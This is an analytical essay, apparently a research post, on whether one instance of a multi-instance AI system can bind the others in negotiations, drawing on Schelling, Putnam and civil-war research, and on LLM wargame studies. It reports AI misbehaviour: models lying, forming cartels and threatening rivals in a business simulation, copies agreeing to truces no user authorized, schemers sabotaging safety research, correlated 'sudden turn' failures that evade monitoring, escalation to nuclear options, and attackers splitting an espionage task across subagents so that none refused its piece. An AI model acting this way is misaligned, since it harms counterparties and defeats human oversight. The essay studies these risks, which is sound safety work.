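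Anderson's larger worry is that training could make copies more combative. If developers reward each agent for its own part in a shared task, agents may learn to claim unearned credit or to hide their work so others cannot take it. Competition could teach worse habits. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business contest, Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic traced this behaviour to business training and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of Opus 4.8's training.

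Training of this sort would make every copy more competitive without determining which copies were on the same side. Lasting sides would form only if a developer trained some copies separately from the rest, or if someone let copies build up separate records over a long time. A company could do the latter unintentionally by giving each department an agent with a permanent memory and keeping those agents for years.

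## Whether one instance can bind the others

When the fourth subagent promises that firm A will not sue, the fifth still has the credentials to file the suit. Human negotiators also often make promises that parliaments, generals or later governments will have to keep. This lack of control can be a handicap, but it sometimes gets a side a better deal.

### Tied hands

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) starts its explanation with the bargaining range, the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. Within that range, each side would rather concede a little more than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other. Any settlement is therefore open to further pressure unless one side can show that it cannot concede more.

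In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who can see the bet must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

Divisions within a side can commit it to a position, as the bet does. Before wage talks, union leaders may persuade their members that the employer can afford $2 and that only incompetent negotiators would come back with much less. The leaders could then lose their posts by accepting $1.60, and the employer knows it. An American president's negotiators are in a similarly strong position when Congress has limited by law what they can offer and will not meet again in time to change it. An agent's own interests can also make a commitment more credible.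 An insurance company can threaten to go to court more credibly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

The tactic works only if the other side can see the constraint, and the house seller might pay the third party to cancel the bet. Both sides may also bind themselves at once. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter in a society where everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Each may sign a final demand before the other's letter arrives, and if the demands are incompatible, there can be no sale.

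Firm A could try this by telling its fourth subagent to accept nothing below 65 units and letting firm B read the instruction. But firm A can rewrite that instruction in minutes. Schelling's messenger is convincing because he is too far from home to get new orders before time runs out. With an AI system, something other than distance would have to keep the firm from changing the instruction in time.

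### Approval at home

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, treats an international negotiation as two games played at once. At Level I, negotiators try to reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each side's own people decide whether to accept it. Acceptance may mean a formal vote or any other approval or cooperation the agreement needs, such as that of trade unions in a debtor country. Putnam calls the set of agreements that a side's people would accept its **win-set**. The negotiators can succeed only if the two win-sets overlap.

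In the dispute over 100 units, the bargaining range ran from 50 to 70 for A. If a general in A can block any deal that gives A less than 65, the range shrinks to between 65 and 70, and A does better than the 60 it might otherwise have accepted. But if a party leader in B can also block any deal that gives A more than 60, no settlement is possible. If A and B then fight, both can expect to do worse than they would have with the split at 60. Either veto alone would have helped its own side.

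Putnam distinguishes two ways of breaking a promise. In **voluntary defection**, a player breaks it to gain something. In **involuntary defection**, a negotiator means to keep it but cannot get the necessary approval. For example, American negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. The two can be hard to tell apart because a negotiator who has changed his mind may blame his parliament.

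The difference matters because a threat of punishment works only on someone who can choose whether to keep a promise. A negotiator who expects to meet the other side again has a reason to keep his word, but he still can't keep it if his colleagues overrule him. The United States responded to the Selling Price failure with a 1974 law guaranteeing that Congress would vote on a trade agreement as a whole, without amending it.

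Divided governments can keep their promises. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan pledged to seek faster growth, and President Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil. Putnam found that a minority within each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding, and used the summit to get it. Germany and Japan carried out their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices. He could have broken his promise then, but his administration took it seriously and eventually fulfilled it.

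Division within a country can even increase the number of agreements it could approve. Suppose 45 percent of voters prefer treaty X to no treaty and no treaty to treaty Y, while another 45 percent rank the three in the opposite order. The remaining 10 percent like Y best but prefer either treaty to none. Each treaty would then win 55 percent in a vote against no treaty. If 90 percent had shared the first group's ranking, only X could have passed. A foreign government may therefore find it easier to reach a deal with a divided country if the division is over which deal to make. Putnam finds the opposite when everyone at home wants the same thing but some are more willing to risk having no deal.

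### Replaced leaders, veto players and spoilers

A promise can also fail because its maker leaves office. The new leader has not staked a reputation on the promise and may have won power by attacking it. Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli prime minister who signed the Oslo Accords with the Palestinians, was assassinated in November 1995. Six months later Israelis elected Benjamin Netanyahu, who had opposed the accords.

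Limits on what a leader can concede may also prolong wars. Horowitz, a political scientist, compared governments fighting civil wars and found that highly authoritarian ones tended to have shorter wars and democracies longer ones. Of the explanations he tested, limits on concessions had the strongest support and tolerance for wartime losses the weakest.

The best evidence on the effect of having more parties who can block an agreement also comes from civil wars. For *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006), David Cunningham assembled monthly data on all the parties to each civil war begun since the Second World War. He counted as veto players those who had to approve a settlement before the war could end. Wars with more veto players lasted much longer. He later estimated in *The effects of veto players on conflict severity* (2011) that a war with four veto players was nearly four times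 as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two.

Cunningham gives three reasons. With more parties, fewer settlements satisfy everyone, as in the example of the general and the party leader. Each party also has more opponents whose strength it must judge. Finally, alliances shift, and a party may hold out, hoping to get better terms by signing last. His book *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars* adds that more people die in wars with more veto players and that the peace afterwards is shorter. These are correlations, and some of the causation could run the other way, since a long war gives rebel groups time to split. The monthly counts help address this because they track changes in the number of parties.

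He also compared Burundi with neighbouring Rwanda. In Burundi, negotiations began only after years of war and took about a decade to include all the important rebel groups. Rwanda's war had only two combatants, who began talking early and signed an agreement in 1993, but extremists on the government's side organized a genocide the following year. Having fewer parties made it easier to reach an agreement in Rwanda, but it did not ensure that everyone on each side would honour it.

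Division within one side seems to cause similar problems. In *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining* (2013), the political scientist Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham tracked yearly changes in the structure of self-determination movements and found that the more fragmented ones were more often involved in civil wars. One explanation is that a government cannot be sure all the factions of a divided movement will honor what its negotiators sign.

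People who oppose a deal can exploit that doubt. Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism*, describe how "spoilers" attack to convince the enemy that moderates on the spoilers' own side cannot be trusted. On their account, Iranian radicals seized American hostages in Tehran in 1979 because relations between the two countries were improving. Three days earlier, Iran's moderate prime minister had been photographed shaking hands with the American national security adviser.

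*Sabotaging the Peace* (2002) uses a game-theoretic model to show when spoilers are likely to succeed. The model implies that attacks do more damage when the other side thinks the moderates are strong than when it thinks they are weak. Suppose B believes there is a 70 percent chance that A's leader sincerely wants peace, and then somebody from A attacks. The table uses invented figures to show how B should revise that belief.

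| B's view of A's leader | Chance of an attack if the leader is sincere | Chance of an attack if not | B's trust after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20% | 80% | 37% |
| Weak | 70% | 80% | 67% |

An attack is good evidence of bad faith if the leader is strong, because a sincere and strong leader would probably have stopped it, but a weak leader might have failed to stop it even if sincere. For example, during the Israeli–Palestinian talks, the model's main case, only about a third of Israelis in April 1994 believed that the Palestinian leadership could control terrorism in the areas it was about to take over. Hamas attacks that month did not prevent the two sides from signing an agreement in May.

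Firm B could reason the same way about an AI system. If firm A's orchestrator can read every subagent's context and withdraw its credentials, firm B will find it hard to believe that a lawsuit was one subagent's mistake. Firm A therefore gains credibility by advertising tight control, but loses more credibility if that control fails.

### Alice and Bob as thousands of instances

In DiGiovanni's 2026 model of AI bargaining, two agents, Alice and Bob, may be able to make kinds of commitment that people cannot. Each chooses a **program**, a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if the talks fail. A program can take the other agent's program into account. For example, Alice could choose a program under which she demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually have him give in. Otherwise, she insists on at least 50 percent and fights if they disagree.

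The model divides time at a moment *T*, when each agent first knows which single program the other has committed to. After *T*, they exchange demands and either split the resource or carry out their threats. Before *T*, an agent can commit to limits on its program, open or close a channel for learning about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. Alice might close her channel so that Bob gains nothing by committing first to a high demand. This is risky because Bob may do the same.

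To simplify, DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible, that neither agent has private information in Fearon's sense, and that only two agents interact at a time, so concern for reputation plays no explicit part. He also leaves out the choices of the agents' human developers. He expects real commitments to be less than fully credible, but doubts that this would greatly change which measures against conflict are most promising. In other respects he assumes less than game theorists usually do. He doesn't require Alice and Bob to maximize expected utility or to reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own.

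If Alice is a system of thousands of instances, assuming full credibility sets aside most of the difficulty. A program chosen by one instance is Alice's program only if it governs every instance that could start the fight, and Bob needs to know that it does. He might verify the program of the instance he is talking to, conclude that *T* has passed, and then face another instance that follows different instructions. Closing the information channel is also harder, because any instance that hears of Bob's commitment can tell the rest.

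The model allows for change over time. Alice can hand her later decisions to a successor with particular goals, which DiGiovanni counts as a partial commitment. This covers one agent replacing another, but not many agents acting at once.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, suggests that an AI might make a credible commitment by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. Each of two AIs could then promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other has made the same promise. This resembles Schelling's agent with unchangeable orders, except that the other side can read the orders.

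Firm B could audit the fourth subagent, confirm that it must honour any settlement, and still learn nothing about the fifth, which is the one that can sue. If the system can start new instances at any time, even an audit of all the present ones will soon be out of date. Firm B would do better to examine the scaffold's rules on access to the credentials and check that firm A cannot secretly change them.

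Binding subagents can also cause a deadlock. The Center describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. The demands add up to 120 percent, as with Schelling's two letters. Each AI could promise to back down if the demands clash, but the other might exploit this by demanding more.

One of the Center's proposals is a renegotiation program. Each side keeps its original demand, but if the demands clash and both sides have such a program, they look for a less harmful way to have the same conflict. Firms A and B might replace the lawsuit with private arbitration that has the same odds but costs each of them 2 units instead of 10. This works only if neither firm responds to the cheaper clash by raising its demand. Every instance with the power to sue must also know about the arrangement, since one that doesn't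 could still take the case to court.

### Where a promise gets lost

Most research on these problems concerns deals between AI developers and their own models. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers a model that secretly works against its developer's safety efforts but is too weak to have much chance of taking power. The developer offers to give money to a foundation that would further the model's interests. In return, the model reveals that it is misaligned, stops sabotaging research and reports security flaws. The foundation would hold most of the money until better tools let people judge whether the model kept its side.

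Redwood applies Fearon's three causes of war to such deals. It thinks truly indivisible issues are rare. Private information is a problem because a model that admits to hidden goals weakens its position. But Redwood thinks the main obstacle is that people may struggle to make promises the model can believe. The model's own promises are also a problem, because it negotiates in one conversation and has to comply in all the others.

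By default, the model will not remember the negotiation afterwards. Redwood suggests that the model could write a summary for the developer to place at the start of later prompts, or use a signal that only it would recognize. Redwood thinks the best option is probably to train the model on documents about the deal, so that it knows about the deal without being told each time. Firm A has the same problem on a smaller scale when its fourth subagent makes a promise that the fifth must keep.

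An instance that receives the message may still doubt who sent it. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that a model usually cannot tell an employee of its developer from a customer pretending to be one. Developers also test models with large numbers of fictional situations, so an offer could easily be another test. Even a genuine employee may lack the authority to commit the company, let alone a future government. Those dealing with an instance may also doubt its authority. Copies of a model have agreed to truces that no user authorized, and firm B cannot tell from a polite message whether the fourth subagent has firm A's permission to settle.

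A promise a model makes under one prompt can mean something different to it under another. Redwood warns that a model may be fragmented, for instance scheming in some contexts and only trying to score well on its task in others. A promise it made while scheming might not influence it when it is only trying to score well. Some models may also agree to a deal for no particular reason, even though they had never done anything the deal would stop.

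Retraining makes the problem of Rabin's successor worse. A new prime minister knows what the last one signed, but if firm A moves to a newer model halfway through a two-year agreement, the new model knows of the promise only from the records it receives, and its training may have given it different dispositions. Redwood expects that successive misaligned models might well have different goals, which is why an early one could prefer a deal with humans to waiting for its successors. A successor with different goals would also have little reason to keep the early model's promises. Forethought proposes that developers save the weights of every model they have deployed, along with the prompts from experiments that deceived it, so that they can compensate it later. This would help developers keep their own promises, but it would not make a new model keep the promises of the old one.

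Finally, it is unclear whom firm B should punish for a broken promise. Reputation restrains players who expect to meet again, but a subagent usually stops existing when its task is done. Firm B could refuse to deal with that model, but the model serves many other customers, possibly including firm B. An operator with a bad reputation could also return under a new name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mentions the Sybil attack, in which one person undermines a network by creating many false identities. This is a concern with agents because they are easy to create.

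### Deals that one instance can keep

These obstacles do not rule out every deal, because a single instance can keep some promises by itself. Suppose a developer offers an instance a payment for demonstrating a hidden flaw in its own behaviour. The instance demonstrates the flaw, the developer checks it and pays, and the exchange is over. This can work even if another instance would have refused and this one will remember nothing tomorrow. The model only has to behave differently when someone offers it a deal, and care whether people keep their side of it.

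Inconsistency between instances limits what a developer can get from a deal, because some deals work only if many instances keep them. A developer that wants months of honest research from a model it suspects of sabotage needs many instances to keep to the deal across many different tasks. A promise never to seize power is of little use unless nearly every instance keeps it in every situation where an attempt might succeed.

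The same applies to the two firms. Firm A's fourth subagent can exchange one set of documents for another without binding anyone else. It can also transfer computing capacity immediately if it has access to that capacity. But when it promises that firm A will not sue, it makes that promise on behalf of every instance that could sue.

Small deals might also lead to larger ones, since a record of payments would give later models some reason to trust the developer. Redwood favours paying at once when a model can immediately show better behaviour. A sceptic can reply that an inconsistent model's response to an offer may reveal little more than its sensitivity to wording. No one yet knows whether a more consistent successor would respond the same way, or would consider the earlier payments relevant to itself.

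### Ways to hold the other instances

Training is the only method that could reach every copy of a model wherever it runs. Under Forethought's draft policy, the developer would reserve "honesty tags" for statements it promises are true, train models to recognize the tags, filter them out of customers' messages, and log each authorized use. DiGiovanni suggests writing norms of impartial bargaining into the published document that describes how a model should behave. Measures like these suit a developer's standing promises better than a contract between two firms. Firm A rents its model and usually cannot retrain it, and a promise trained into the shared weights would also affect the copies that work for firm B. The developer could later train the promise out.

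Firm A has more control over its scaffold. Suppose 1,000 instances hold the credentials to sue, and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of overlooking the promise. The chance that at least one will sue is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 percent. If only one instance holds the credentials, the chance is 0.1 percent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the figure for 1,000 instances would probably be lower than 63 percent, but a single misleading prompt could then lead many of them to sue at once. Taking the credentials away from all but one instance is safer than reminding the others of the promise.

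A penalty like the one in Schelling's bet leaves firm A able to sue but gives it less reason to. Suppose the firms settle at 60, and new evidence then raises firm A's chance in court to 0.85. After costs of 10, suing would be worth 75 units, so firm A has a reason to break its promise. If it had deposited 20 units that firm B would receive if firm A sued, suing would be worth only 55, and firm A would rather keep the settlement. The deposit deters voluntary defection, but it would not stop a subagent that didn't know about it, though firm B would still get the 20 units. Restricting the credentials guards against such involuntary defection, but does little if firm A changes its mind and can give them back. To address both kinds of defection, firm B would need both measures or a third party to hold the credentials.

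Identifiers would help firm B know whom it is dealing with. Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance an ID that could carry certified facts about it, such as which tools it can use and how much autonomy its user has authorized. They also describe **identity binding**, which links an agent to a person or company after checking who they are. The fourth subagent's ID might then show that it acts for firm A and that firm A has allowed it to settle for 55 units or more.

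An ID is useful only if many other parties recognize it. Someone could strip identifying data from a message, and users may not want their names attached to everything their agents do. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the names and reveal them when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Even a perfect ID would describe only the instance that carries it. To learn whether that instance's promise binds the others, firm B would need a certificate that covers the whole scaffold and can be revoked if firm A changes the rules.

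Firm A could avoid much of this by using a single instance to negotiate, hold the credentials and keep the record of what it has agreed. The same instance would make the promise and have to keep it. But this arrangement would combine two jobs that firm A may have good reasons to separate, since one confused or deceived instance could both accept a bad deal and file a needless suit. The arrangement also lasts only as long as that instance's context. If an agreement runs for years, a replacement will have to take over from notes, and firm B will again depend on how the scaffold handles those notes.

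For ordinary business, the most practical remedy is probably to hold the operator responsible. Firm A is a legal person, unlike its AI agents. If a court treats the settlement as firm A's own contract, firm B does not need to know which instance broke it or why. Identity binding could provide evidence that an agent made the contract on firm A's behalf. Liability also gives firm A a reason to design its scaffold carefully, because it would pay for involuntary defections as well as deliberate ones. Chan and colleagues note that responsibility might be shared among the employee who used the agent, the managers who reviewed its work and the company. But a judgment can come years after the damage, and it is little use against an operator that has no money or that nobody can identify. There is usually no court that can enforce a judgment between two governments.

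A court also can't do much when the AI itself makes the promise, as in Redwood's deals. The model has no property to seize, so the main thing it can lose is the payment that the foundation is holding for it. The trustees would have to decide how many breaches to allow before withholding that payment. If they withheld it after a single breach, a model with 1,000 instances, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of slipping, would be paid only 37 percent of the time, however sincerely it had agreed. If they overlooked up to five breaches, they would nearly always pay a sincere model, but a dishonest one could break its promise five times, perhaps when it mattered most, and still be paid.

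## Whether internal division makes escalation more likely

The danger of internal division depends partly on whether one part of a system can start a fight alone or needs the others to agree.

If five government offices each have an independent 10 percent chance of wanting to attack during a crisis, and any of them can attack alone, the chance of an attack is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41 percent. If all five must agree, it is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or one in 100,000. A single decision-maker with the same inclination would have a 10 percent chance of attacking.

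### Acts that nobody ordered

Usually only a government's leaders can decide to go to war, but lower-level units can still act in ways that could lead to war. The nuclear accidents Sagan studied, the naval operations that worried Posen and the U-2 that strayed over Soviet territory in 1962 all came from units doing their ordinary jobs. Each extra unit adds another chance of such an act, and adding instances to an AI system costs far less than adding ships to a navy.

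An essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes a hypothetical scenario in which two states' cyber agents could start a conflict in this way. An agent assigned to break into networks may learn that more aggressive attacks work better, and one assigned to protect a network may learn that active defence works better than passive defence. Each does the job its state gave it, but together they could draw the two states into escalating attacks. As a precedent for machines accidentally harming each other's owners, the essay cites the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another contributed to a 15-minute fall in American share prices that cost about $1 trillion.

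Dividing a task can also remove a check, because nobody sees all of it. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage. According to Anderson, the group had Claude break the operation into harmless-looking pieces, which other Claude subagents then carried out. An instance that would have refused the whole operation had no obvious reason to refuse its piece. The same can happen unintentionally, as when agents with narrow jobs in the AI consultancies ignored ethics.

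The other side usually sees only the act and may mistake it for policy. The agents in Anthropic's conflicting-tasks experiment made this mistake about one another when they assumed their rivals were obstructing them on purpose.

### Leaders who gain more than they pay

Division can also lead to a war that somebody deliberately chooses. Fearon set aside the case in which leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while others bear its costs. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models this case. It defines a leader's **political bias** as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of the costs. A general who would receive 8 percent of the gains and bear 2 percent of the costs has a bias of 4. A leader whose two shares are equal has a bias of 1, and one who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1.

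In the dispute over 100 units, war would bring A 60 units on average and cost it 10. A leader with bias *b* counts each unit won *b* times as heavily as each unit of cost, so the leader values war at 60*b* − 10 and a settlement of *x* units at *bx*. The two are equal when *x* is 60 − 10/*b*, the least the leader will accept.

If A already holds 55 units, a leader with a bias of 1 keeps the peace, because the minimum that leader will accept is 50. With a bias of 4, the minimum rises to 57.5 and the leader attacks, although the country as a whole can expect only 50 from a war.

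B could prevent this attack by conceding another 2.5 units. In this simple version some bargain always remains, because even a very biased leader bears some cost from a war. In Jackson and Morelli's own model, bias can rule out every bargain. In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. Each country therefore expects to gain 0.5 × 40, or 20, and to lose 10 + 0.5 × 40, or 30. An unbiased leader would avoid the war, but a leader with a bias above 1.5 wants it, since 20 × 1.5 is 30. If both leaders have a bias of 3, no payment can prevent the war.

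When one leader has a bias of 3 and the other is unbiased, the unbiased side pays 10 units for peace. Citizens may therefore benefit from choosing a leader who is keener on war than they are, as long as the other country doesn't do the same. This resembles Schelling's tactic of tying one's own hands, and it carries a similar risk of war even if only one side tries it. If the winner would take 60 units instead of 40, the biased leader would want almost 17 to stay at peace, but the unbiased side would still pay no more than 10, so they would fight.

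Two unbiased leaders, by contrast, always avoid war in this model if they can pay each other and commit to peace. Jackson and Morelli suggest that this may be why democracies rarely fight one another, assuming their leaders are less biased on average. Without commitment, a payment that is too large can lead to war, as can one that is too small. In another example, a challenger with a bias of 4 stays at peace after receiving 8 units but attacks after receiving 10, because the larger payment raises its chance of winning from about a half to three-quarters.

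There is evidence that personal stakes affect what politicians support. *No Kin in the Game*, by McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, examines congressional votes during the conscription-era wars of the twentieth century, comparing US legislators who had draft-age sons with those who had daughters of the same age. Having a draft-age son reduced voting for conscription by 7 to 11 percentage points, and support recovered once he was too old to be drafted. Since chance largely determines a child's sex, party or ideology is unlikely to explain the difference. Because voting for conscription is different from voting for war, this evidence supports the model only indirectly.

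An AI instance bears none of the harm or expense of a fight, so its bias depends on what its instructions and training lead it to count. If nobody has told firm A's fifth subagent to subtract the expense of a lawsuit, its bias is in effect infinite. Adding one sentence to its instructions could correct this, which is much easier than changing a general's ambitions. But firm A might deliberately leave the sentence out to get a better offer, and firm B might do the same.

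### Vetoes, delay and dissent

Giving each official a veto can neutralize biased officials if the veto applies to attacks rather than settlements. Suppose three officials have biases of 1 (unbiased), 3 and 4, and would accept no less than 50, 56.7 and 57.5 units. If A holds 55 units and any official can order an attack, the two biased officials would do so. If all three must approve an attack, the unbiased official blocks it. But if all three must approve a settlement and war follows without one, the most biased official decides, and A will fight unless it gets at least 57.5 units. In a legal dispute, firm A should therefore require several approvals to file a suit, but think carefully before requiring them to accept an offer.

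Delay can help by giving people time to change their minds, as both Kennedy brothers did about the air strike. AI systems may not allow such pauses. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's moves in several strategy scenarios. He found, on evidence he describes as anecdotal, that even models aware of the risk of escalation could be drawn into a spiral of moves and countermoves. He imagines agents trading dozens of moves a day while their human leaders watch. A scaffold could impose a waiting period before any hostile act, though a side that fears a first strike may be unwilling to accept one.

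Dissent is harder to build in, because it requires members who actually disagree. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gives its main finding in its title. Discussion can also push a human group further in the direction it already favoured, but *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) found no such tendency by default in language models. Across 24 configurations, discussion moved the agents' opinions by an average of −0.09 points on the scale, although the result varied considerably between configurations.

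Groups may still reach harsher conclusions than individuals on some subjects. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), groups of three agents discussed moral dilemmas over several rounds and then reflected privately. The groups were more utilitarian than agents working alone, meaning they were more willing to harm some people for a greater total benefit. People who argue for striking first in a crisis often reason this way, but the experiment did not involve crises or weapons.

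### When copies fail together

Unlike the five offices in the opening example, copies of one model often don't make their decisions independently, which changes both the risk from mistakes and the value of vetoes. In the table, each of 1,000 instances has a 0.1 percent chance of committing a hostile act, and each of three reviewers approves 10 percent of bad acts.

| | Independent instances | Perfectly correlated copies |
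|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one of 1,000 acts | 63% | 0.1% |
| Number that act when any do | Usually one or two | All 1,000 |
| Share of bad acts that pass all three reviewers | 0.1% | 10% |

The average number of hostile acts is one in both cases. Independent instances are much more dangerous if a single act could start a war, as a missile launch might. The correlated copies are worse if the other side can tolerate a few incidents but not hundreds, because they all act together once in 1,000 trials, whereas independent instances produce more than ten hostile acts only about once in 100 million trials.

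Even partial correlation between reviewers' errors makes review much less effective. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10 percent of bad acts, and half of those misses come from a blind spot they all share. About 5 percent of bad acts will then get past all three, 50 times as many as with independent reviewers. But independent reviewers also block more justified acts. If each wrongly refuses 10 percent of them and any one refusal blocks an act, three independent reviewers will block 27 percent, while three identical ones will block 10 percent.

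Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argued in August 2026 that developers underestimate correlated failure. He describes a "sudden turn", in which a particular situation makes many instances of a model misbehave at once. Much of the worry about dangerous AI concerns a model that secretly pursues the same bad goal in every context, but Anderson points out that a sudden turn could make a model dangerous without any such goal.

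He describes two ways this could happen. Bad ideas might spread from agent to agent, as they seem to have done during the attack on Hugging Face. Or many agents might encounter the same thing in a shared environment, such as a company's main code repository, and all react badly to it. In the second case the instances need not communicate, so monitoring their messages would not reveal the problem beforehand. Evidence that a model has no lasting hidden goals would not rule out this kind of failure.

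Anderson considers correlated failures less dangerous than deliberate plotting by many instances, but he admits that nobody yet knows how strongly misbehaviour spreads. He cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that spread between agents is currently easy to prevent, though he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate. He recommends always using a different model to monitor a group of agents, preferably one from a different family.

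Using a different model as a reviewer does not make the review fully independent, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on one collection of tests and 60 percent on another, about double the baseline rates or more. The errors of more accurate models matched more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Majority voting therefore overrules a lone correct dissenter, whereas a veto would let that dissenter stop a bad act but would also let mistaken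 dissenters stop good ones.

Researchers disagree about how much it helps to choose a reviewer from another model family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models with shared characteristics tended to make more similar mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which asked models to roughly estimate quantities, found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. Repeated answers from one model varied almost independently around that model's average for a question. But different models' averages were often wrong in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases. The models were small, and estimating quantities is very different from judging whether to attack.

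*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlation weakens a vote. *N* voters with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair are worth only *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent voters. With a correlation of 0.5, three voters count as 1.5 and a thousand count as slightly less than two. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for panels of AI judges. If firm A's orchestrator reports that 50 subagents agree that a lawsuit is justified, the number of subagents should therefore carry little weight.

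### Crisis simulations with language models

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether division causes escalation. Such a test would run the same crisis many times, sometimes with one instance deciding for a state and sometimes with a team of instances, each with its own context. Researchers have run many crisis simulations with language models, but nearly all use a single instance to decide for each state.

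In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had eight agents each run a country, with another model describing the consequences of their actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in that study every model escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and all were prone to arms races. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) extended the method to legal and moral risks. The rules of NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a wargame about a conflict in the Arctic, treated Russia as a unitary actor by requiring the AI that played it to produce one national decision each turn.

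*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed of these experiments. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games, and 76 percent of games reached strategic nuclear threats. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. GPT-5.2 lost every game against another model when there was no deadline but won three-quarters when there was one, largely because it became far more willing to escalate.

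Payne included a small element of organizational failure. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the computer had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. These accidents represented miscommunication, unauthorized action or a technical fault, and only the affected side learned that the change was accidental. They occurred in 86 percent of the games. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war through such accidents, while Gemini chose it deliberately once.

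The models could misread policy as well as accidents. Once a crisis became serious, Claude often escalated further than it had announced, which Payne interprets as a strategy. GPT-5.2 suggested that Claude might be unable to "reliably control" its escalation. Some models also saw an advantage in their own accidents, reasoning that a rival would now think them reckless and give way.

These games cannot show how much the accidents contributed, because Payne does not report a matching set without them. The accidents also only made actions more severe. The simulation has no equivalent of an officer refusing to fire or an official delaying an order. One leader's profile described him as someone who values consulting his advisers, but he had none. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* cautions more generally that such games provide data on language models, and that commentators have drawn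 much broader conclusions from Payne's study.

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) come slightly closer to comparing one mind with several. They gave six models the same briefings and choices as groups of students who had represented countries or organizations in four simulations. The models matched the students' choices 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. The students and nearly all the models chose more severe actions as the simulations went on. But the study compares groups of people with single models, so any difference could arise because the students were human or because they worked in groups.

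*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the closest to a test of advisers. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams of six, either stating the team's decision directly or first writing out a discussion among its members. Adding the discussion made the choices more aggressive, measured as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones. It also made passive options, such as holding fire, less likely.

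That is weak evidence that consulting advisers is dangerous, because a single instance wrote every speaker's lines. The speakers had no private information and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the team did. With longer discussions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became about as aggressive as the human teams, while GPT-4o tended to become more so. These models are also long out of date. NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a similar exercise in which GPT-4 played each member of an American government committee as well as the whole committee.

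Asking a model the same question several times gives some idea of what separate instances might do. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, varying the country and the wording, and asked every question five times. In the scenarios about escalation, all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

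The five runs can stand in for five advisers who have the same facts and do not talk to each other. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose a nuclear option, nearly always a threat, in about a fifth of its answers, and 78 percent of those answers came from questions on which its runs were split. A state that needed all five advisers to agree would therefore have taken a nuclear option on roughly 5 percent of questions, compared with nearly half if any one adviser could have acted alone.

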